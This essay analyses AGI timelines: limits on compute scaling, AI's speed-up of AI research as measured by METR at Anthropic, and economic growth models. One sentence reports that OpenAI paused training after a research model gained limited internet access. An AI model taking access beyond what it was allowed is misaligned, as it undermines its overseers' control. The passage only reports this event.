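In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a company could probably train a model using about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. That is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The table shows the largest training run that each limit would allow.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
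|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at sites spread across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images and other data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time for steps that must run in sequence | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The lowest limit determines how far computing power can grow, and in 2024 Epoch AI expected that limit to be electricity, followed by chips. Its conclusion has changed little since. Its 2025 report *AI in 2030* found that the main trends would probably last until 2030, and the November 2026 edition of its dashboard supports the same conclusion. The dashboard does put past growth in training compute at fivefold a year, compared with fourfold in the 2024 estimate.

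Grok 4's training run is the largest for which Epoch AI gives a figure, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 2030 estimate is 400 times that. Training runs would reach that size in spring 2029 if they grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, or in early 2032 if they grew 2.5-fold a year.

### Chips

The slower rate matters because the supply of chips is growing at that rate. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

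Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if AI companies take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share doubled every year, OpenAI would be using all the world's AI compute by about the end of 2028. Long before then, it would be competing for compute with its rivals and its own customers, whose demand for AI output is already growing much faster than supply.

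Companies have also made training runs last longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth since 2018. A run of more than a year makes little sense, because by the end the company could have started again with better methods. Epoch AI therefore thinks growth may slow after 2027 unless companies add chips faster.

Larger investments in computing power also take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates a wait of about six months for up to $1 billion of chips, two to three years for a $10–30 billion data centre with its own power plant, and four to five years for a new $300 billion chip factory. With a two-year wait, a company that wants to keep increasing its computing power fivefold a year has to order 25 times its present capacity before seeing what the next two years' models can do.

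The biggest sites have kept pace so far. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running for 100 days at 40% of its theoretical speed, it could carry out about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times the total used to train Grok 4. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a single site could carry out the full 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days by about the end of 2029. The next large expansion on Epoch AI's dashboard would be slower, as Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which implies a doubling time of about eleven months.

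### Power and grid connections

The training run Epoch AI describes for 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts of power, just over 1% of the 477 gigawatts that American power stations produced on average in 2023. Meta used 27 megawatts to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and the 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expects chips to be four times as efficient, a less precise number format to double that efficiency, and the run to last three times as long, so it would need only about 200 times as much power.

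Getting so much power to one place is difficult. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, has about 5 gigawatts of capacity shared among nearly 300 data centres. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. A company can spread a training run over several regions, if the links between them are fast enough, or build its own gas or solar plants. Epoch AI thinks building those plants would take three to five years.

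AI companies can easily afford the power. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which new power infrastructure accounts for only $0.4 billion. Companies are therefore willing to overpay for electricity if they can get it sooner. That may be why projections have risen. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all American data centres would reach up to 90 gigawatts by 2030, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh projects that developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. Both are forecasts of construction, and a finished data centre still needs a grid connection before it can train models.

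### Data and money

Text is less scarce than people often assume. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words, and images, audio and video could perhaps triple the usable data. A developer with 100 times the compute needs only about ten times the data, because the rest of the compute is best spent on a larger model. But at the low end of Epoch AI's range, data would limit a training run to 6 × 10²⁸ operations, less than a third of the 2030 estimate, unless models can generate useful training text themselves.

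Reinforcement learning also needs practice tasks, which companies have to build one field at a time. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress in this kind of training came from better and more varied tasks.

Money looks like the firmest limit in the long run. The cost of training a leading model has been growing 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar grows about 1.49-fold. Together these produce the roughly fivefold annual growth in compute, so most of that growth comes from higher spending. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would take it above $2.5 trillion a year, over three times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together are expected to invest in 2026.

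### Why the yearly chance of AGI may fall after 2030

Spending therefore can't keep growing at this rate much past 2030, unless AI has made the economy far larger by then. If spending levelled off, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved. Tenfold growth would then take nearly six years, compared with about 17 months today.

This matters for timelines because the chance of reaching AGI in a given year depends partly on how much developers scale up that year. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute has a 15% chance of producing AGI if earlier increases haven't. That works out to about 11% a year at today's growth rate, but under 3% if compute grows only as fast as chips improve. A forecaster who reasons this way should expect a long wait if AGI hasn't arrived by 2031. This is one reason a forecast with a median of 2030 can still include a sizeable chance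 that AGI comes after 2050.

The slowdown might start earlier, because reinforcement learning can catch up with pretraining in scale only once. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, if this catch-up caused the recent acceleration in METR's measure, it moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

The main reply is that researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. If better methods alone have the same effect as tripling compute every year, the yearly chance of AGI in the same illustration would fall from about 17% to 10% when spending levels off. AGI in the 2030s would still be quite likely.

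The reply depends on the assumption that methods keep improving when compute growth slows, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms, so a slowdown in compute slows algorithmic progress too. If the time horizon grows as a fixed power of compute, halving compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year would lengthen METR's doubling time from 131 days to about 230. The model assumes that AI researchers could not keep progress going on a fixed stock of chips.

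### Permission to build and train

Expansion also depends on public consent and, increasingly, on companies' own approval. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 measures in ten states. When a town refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it elsewhere, so these votes probably cause delays and push developers to worse sites rather than reduce total capacity. State or national limits would be harder to avoid.

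AI companies have also stopped work voluntarily, though briefly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August the company had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning.

Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps slightly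 more, since Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the delay would hardly change when anyone reaches AGI.

A rule on how companies use their models could matter more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly better model to help develop the next one. In Lifland's modelling, applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but even a five-month delay wouldn't turn a short timeline into a long one.

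Pachocki instead suggests limits on pretraining error that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies held back on pretraining would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and if Ord is right about its returns, each further gain would be expensive.

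### The slowdown that would undercut short timelines

A shortage of computing power, data or electricity is unlikely to make forecasts of AGI in 2027 wrong. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have already started most of the sites they will use that year. Shortages are a greater risk to forecasts for 2029 or 2030.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest training run by the end of 2028 should reach about 1.4 × 10²⁹ operations. If it grows only as fast as the chip supply has been growing, the figure will be about 1.2 × 10²⁸. Companies often keep the size of their runs secret, but these figures differ more than tenfold, so outsiders can tell which is closer from the size and power supply of the data centres.

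If OpenAI's pretraining error had also gone back to falling by about 0.02 a year, the lower figure would seriously weaken the case for AGI by 2030, because better methods would not be making up for the missing compute. Some warning should come earlier, in 2027, when companies need to order chips, turbines and grid connections for the sites of the largest 2029 runs. If they cancel or postpone those orders, they can't recover the lost time by spending more in 2028.

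## Whether AI will speed up AI research

Computing power may grow more slowly after 2030, but AI companies can also make progress by finding better ways to use the chips they have. AI already helps with that research. Forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028 assume that this help compounds, with each model speeding up work on its successor. If it doesn't compound, AGI may still arrive, but at the pace that human researchers and new data centres allow.

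### Faster coding, faster research and faster progress

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a given kind of work, so 2x means twice as fast. Coding uplift covers only writing software. Labour uplift covers everything researchers do, including choosing experiments, interpreting results and attending meetings. The speed-up in overall progress is how much faster the models improve.

These three numbers can differ widely at the same company. Suppose a researcher spends half of each day coding, and AI makes that half four times as fast but does nothing for the rest. The day's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625 of a day, so a coding uplift of 4x gives a labour uplift of only 1.6x. Overall progress speeds up even less, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, and part of each model's improvement comes from a larger training run.

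Ryan Greenblatt defines labour uplift strictly in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. AI gives a company a 4x uplift if the company would do equally well with no AI but with every technical employee working four times as fast at everything, from coding to meetings. By that definition, many reported uplifts look too high.

### Trials and surveys of programmers

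The most careful experiment so far found that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR (2025) asked experienced open-source developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84x. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

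Those tools are now nearly two years old, and METR has tried to repeat the measurement with newer ones. The follow-up found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR (2026) considers the result unreliable. Many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it could not accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once. The developers who gain most from AI probably stayed away, so the true uplift was probably higher. This problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

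Surveys don't have that problem, but they depend on people judging their own speed, which the developers in the 2025 trial did badly. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4x to 2x. The increase in speed probably overstates the increase in value, since people use AI for extra work they would otherwise have judged not worth doing. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents, which is one reason METR doubts that the gains are as large as the others reported.

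Anthropic's staff report the steepest rise in coding uplift, from 1.25x to 4x in surveys over the seven months to April 2026. By October, the average in informal emoji polls of staff was about 12x. Anthropic also found that its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that the results were weak evidence, criticising the small sample and the framing of the questions.

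Greenblatt's estimates are much lower. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he put the uplift for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of 2026. He thought it very unlikely that Mythos had raised labour uplift to 4x.

The tripling of staff's answers in Anthropic's surveys is better evidence than the size of the answers, because exaggerating by the same factor every time would not make them rise. Staff may have exaggerated more over time, though, if everyone at the company was excited about a new model.

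### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

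The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, the score rose about 15 points per year before October 2025 and about 29 points per year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include models that Anthropic never released, dated from when most employees could use them. Including these models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

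The interval leaves out several sources of error. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before October 2025, so the comparison may start from an unusually low rate.

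Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now try far more ideas. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff saw "signs of life".

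Anyone outside Anthropic has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could list what was missing, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers also can't see why METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers speed up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. METR controlled its own conclusions. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing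 everything might not have settled the matter.

Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The two estimates come from overlapping data, so their agreement is little additional evidence.

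Progress can also speed up sharply because of a new method, without much help from AI systems doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. Most of that speedup came before October 2025, so it is part of METR's baseline and can't explain the newer rise.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

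Doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure. Models improve through larger training runs and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of research labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labour.

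Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted evidence. Allowing for some uncertainty, she puts the range at 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more labour. Her rough guess for today's labour uplift is 10x, close to the 12x in the staff polls.

The table applies the same reasoning to METR's whole range. It assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and it leaves out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

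| Overall pace | Pace with only AI's contribution | Pace of better methods | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| 2x | 1.8x | 2.6x | 6.8x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 4.2x | 18x |

So the labour uplift behind METR's range could be anywhere from what many technical workers already report to enough to transform the company. Even the low end requires a larger labour uplift than Greenblatt's 1.6x from the spring.

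Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, initially accepted METR's conclusion but came to doubt it, partly because of what such uplifts would imply. If output grows with the square root of headcount, working seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI, and Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the newest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. That implies an uplift of only about 1.3x, but it excludes the uplift from GPT-5.2 itself, which came out in December 2025 and was already useful.

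Tadepalli argues that faster growth in the compute used for experiments could also explain the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. In a model by Greenblatt, twice the usual experiment compute would speed up overall progress by 1.24x. The labour uplift implied by OpenAI's survey would contribute a further factor of about 1.1x. Together these multiply to about 1.4x, which matches METR's figure when other companies' models are included.

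AI may indirectly cause some of the gain from extra experiments, because a company whose researchers can test five times as many ideas has a good reason to give them more computing power. But this gain can't compound for long, because each chip moved to experiments is one fewer for training models or serving customers.

Google DeepMind's recent progress is further evidence against a very large uplift. Tadepalli notes that its newest models have caught up on benchmarks, although its internal models had seemed much weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal models greatly sped up research, the gap should have widened. The evidence isn't strong, since a lab that is behind can copy ideas and Google has many chips.

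### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project turns uplift into dates. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues described a simple version of their model, in which the part of coding uplift above 1 grows exponentially. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference. If uplift is *u* today and the part above 1 doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches 20x is

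*d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1))

They guess that 20x corresponds to the automated coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2x and a doubling time of five months. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This gives May 2028. (His own median was earlier, as the history of the group's forecasts shows.)

The table shows how the wait changes with other inputs. The 1.04x is the low end of the results from METR's follow-up trial, and the 4x is from Anthropic's April survey.

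| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 months | 44 months | 62 months |
| 1.2x | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

At a five-month doubling time, even a company where AI barely helped in August 2026 would have an automated coder by April 2030. The threshold matters less than the starting point. Using the full model's threshold of 32x instead of 20x would add less than four months to Kokotajlo's estimate.

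The doubling time matters most, and the evidence for it is poor. Anthropic's surveys imply about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos Preview being ahead of the company's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In METR's survey, respondents put the value uplift from AI at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. They expected 2.5x in March 2027, which implies about 20 months. At that pace, going from 2x to 20x would take more than seven years. Value is a stricter measure than speed, but this forecast is still much slower than the others, and it comes from people who use these tools in their work.

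The full model also simulates AI gradually taking over coding and research, so progress accelerates as the automated coder approaches. METR's finding was higher than the model had predicted. Even Kokotajlo's August version had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7x speed-up from AI alone that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's figures in November (80% of the extra 0.9 in the measured 1.9x is about 0.7). People outside the group were surprised too. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

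The group responded by discarding the simulated histories that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining histories gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Adding the requirement of a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 moved the date later, because it implied slower growth since then. The group also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. All of these estimates rely heavily on Anthropic's data, so they would probably all be wrong if that data were misleading.

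If a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation is wrong. The group mostly concluded that its model was wrong. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3x. Suppose someone trusted the August model and gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7x. If METR's report was five times as likely with such a speed-up as without one, that person should now raise that chance to about 17%. Reaching even odds would take evidence 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it. The redacted material might be that strong, but outsiders can't tell. They could also have good reasons to distrust the August model, which was largely built on guesses about uplift. In that case, METR's report should count for more.

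The filtering also has a technical problem, because the few simulated histories it keeps have the most extreme settings and may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. A model whose forecast has just missed by a wide margin is a weak basis for predicting a date three months ahead.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A constant speed-up would shorten timelines without causing an explosion. If AGI were ten years away at the old pace, a lasting 1.7x speed-up would bring it about four years closer. Reaching AGI within a year or two instead would require a speed-up that keeps growing.

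Whether AI can speed up AI research depends on how quickly research gets harder. Economists and forecasters measure this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency here means how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Once efficiency has doubled, the same chips can do twice as much research, but the next doubling needs more research than the last. If *r* is above 1, the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer. In this simple model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

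| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months |

Ten doublings would make AI about a thousand times as efficient. That could take 3 years or 27, depending on a difference in *r* that nobody can measure well. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of effort and improvement. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but no one has comparable records for those. The value of *r* may also fall as software nears the best that the hardware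 allows, so an explosion could start and then slow down.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could also stop the feedback loop. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises research effort by a factor of only √2. Efficiency gains would then sustain themselves only if *r* were above 2, rather than above 1. In the past, companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so an estimate of *r* that attributes past efficiency gains to researchers alone will be too high.

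One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a company needs half the computing power to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on such models. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully, or stop bad ones early. These replies fail if an idea has to work at the scale of the latest models before anyone can trust it, because those models keep growing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined ten years of data from four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In one version of their analysis, researchers could easily substitute for computing power. In another, which assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models, researchers could hardly substitute for it.

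Research can have bottlenecks, which are necessary tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and these limit how much AI can speed up the whole. If AI made 90% of research instantaneous and left the other 10% unchanged, research would go only ten times as fast. AI does lag far behind on some tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while on typical tasks inside AI companies it is a third to a half as long as on METR's. By these estimates, the time horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked tasks as on typical company tasks.

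*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct answer to the objection, because METR had access to internal information at a company where the bottleneck would appear. But Anthropic redacted the details, and a year is too short to rule out a limit that matters only once AI does most of the work.

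### Erdil's case for long timelines

Erdil combines several of these objections in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. He expects AI to take decades, not years, to automate all remote work. Revenue from AI was then very small compared with the world's wages, and he thinks extending economic trends gives later dates than extending test scores. He also expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to prevent software from improving itself explosively. The historical data can't separate the effect of more researchers from that of more chips, so he sees no good reason to assume that more researchers alone would be enough.

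His third argument is that some of the most important human skills are the hardest for AI. People find chess and mathematics difficult partly because they did not evolve to do either. Acting sensibly over months, noticing what matters and coping with surprises feel easy because people evolved to do them over a very long time. Computers therefore master skills like chess and mathematics early, which is little evidence of how soon they will master the others. If AI needs much more computing power to learn the others, it also needs many more years of building chips and data centres.

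Since Erdil wrote, the best models' time horizon has grown from an hour or two to beyond what METR can reliably measure, much faster than his essay would lead one to expect. His argument about mathematics has held up better, because the proofs of autumn 2026 came before AI could run a shop competently, which is the order he predicted.

The argument about experiments also remains open, and METR's finding is only partial evidence against it. The pace of overall progress could double while companies are buying chips rapidly, then fall when those purchases slow. Tadepalli argues that even a superhuman AI researcher might need data from hospitals, law firms and factories before it could build an AI that does their work, and collecting that data takes time. METR's report covers only AI research, so it provides no evidence on this point. Someone could therefore accept that AI has doubled the pace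 of AI progress and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

### A trial inside an AI company

A randomised trial of research teams would best test the premise. An AI company would give some teams its newest model and others a model from early 2025, with the same computing power for experiments. After six months, it would measure how much each team's new methods had reduced the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. If labour and compute matter equally, teams with the newest model should have made about 3.2 times (√10) as much progress as the others if it gives a labour uplift of 10x, but only about 1.14 times as much if the uplift is 1.3x. Even a small trial could detect the difference, provided the teams didn't share ideas with each other before it ended.

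Companies may refuse to slow down half their researchers, just as many of METR's developers refused to be slowed down. Outsiders can instead watch whether the acceleration lasts. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, and should rise faster if each model speeds up work on the next. If a one-time change caused the acceleration, the rate should fall back towards 15 points a year. Benchmarks near their maximum score would have to be replaced with harder ones, and METR would have to see how much compute went to experiments. Outsiders can also watch the price of computing power. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that rapidly improving algorithms should push it up, because they make every chip more useful.

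The premise would be wrong if the index rose by only about 15 points between October 2026 and October 2027, even though researchers had newer models, training compute was growing at its old rate, and no company had deliberately slowed down. A trial result near 1.14 would explain why the index hadn't risen faster.

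## How quickly capable AI raises output and replaces work

The fifth premise is that AGI, once built, would raise output across the economy within years, not decades. Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth range from less than 0.1 to more than 20 percentage points. Much of that range comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, but economists disagree even about how much an AI that can do almost everything would raise growth.

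### Why growth might explode

A country's economic growth is limited by how slowly it can add workers, because raising and training people takes much longer than building machines. Capital has earned about 35% of American business income since 1950. At that share, by the usual calculation, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only about 27% (2^0.35), while doubling both doubles output. If AI can do the workers' jobs, companies can add labor as quickly as they can build computers.

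*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that such automation could speed up economic growth about tenfold, roughly as the Industrial Revolution did. The AI workforce could expand very fast, and output would jump while companies handed over a large share of existing jobs to AI. A larger workforce would also include more researchers, whose ideas everyone can use at once, so doubling both workers and machines would more than double output.

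How fast the AI workforce could grow depends on what it costs. Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs $20,000, lasts five years and produces $50,000 of output a year, and its owners spend a fifth of that output on more hardware. That spending adds one AI worker for every two existing ones each year, while a fifth of the existing hardware wears out, so the workforce grows by 30% a year. If the hardware costs $50,000 instead, the new machines only replace the old ones and the workforce doesn't grow. An AGI that was very expensive to run per hour would therefore not set off explosive growth until chips became cheaper.

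Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth from AI, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. They think none decisively rules it out, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Erdil expects AI to take decades to automate remote work, so a person can believe in explosive growth without expecting it soon.

The calculation above assumes that the millionth AI worker adds as much as the first. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the two groups disagree largely because economists take production bottlenecks much more seriously.

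### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

The lowest estimates come from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a competitive economy, and for small changes,

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saved

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital together. If a task accounts for 10% of the economy's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 2% more. A firm that saves $20 on a $100 task frees workers and machines that can make about $20 worth of something else.

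Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024 and explained his inputs in a column, *Don't Believe the AI Hype*. Trials of ChatGPT for writing and of an AI assistant in customer service suggested an average saving of 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of all costs. Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks. Multiplying 14.4% by 4.6% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

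Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs that same year and arrived at 0.7 points a year, ten times his estimate, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). Both estimates are now out of date because they relied on evidence about early chatbots. If AI cut the cost of 20% of tasks by 30%, for example, the theorem would give a gain of 6%, nine times Acemoglu's figure.

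Even with better inputs, the formula would leave out new products and scientific discoveries, because it covers only savings on existing tasks. It also breaks down for large changes, such as an AI doing a third of all work at almost no cost. In that case, the gain would depend on the work that remained.

### Bottlenecks

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. For two equally important tasks, done in amounts *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, total output is

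*Y* = (½*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is one half, this simplifies to

*Y* = 1 / (½/*Y*₁ + ½/*Y*₂)

Both tasks start at 1, and so does output. If AI does ten times as much of the first task, output rises to 1.82, and if it does a hundred times as much, output rises to 1.98. With unlimited progress on the first task, its term vanishes and output reaches 2, only double its starting level. Similarly, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses would still need nurses and surgeons.

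The limit is higher if people change jobs. If everyone who did the first task moved to the second and doubled the amount of it done, output would reach 4. But an accountant can't become a surgeon in a year, so this part of the gain would come slowly.

Jones and Tonetti give a general version. If AI does an unlimited amount of the tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula to three values of *s*.

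| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The 33% for cognitive work is a rough figure. Labour earns about two-thirds of American income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. AGI does virtually all such work, so the middle row shows roughly what it could add before people changed jobs or AI improved the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ, which gives a gain of just under a fifth.

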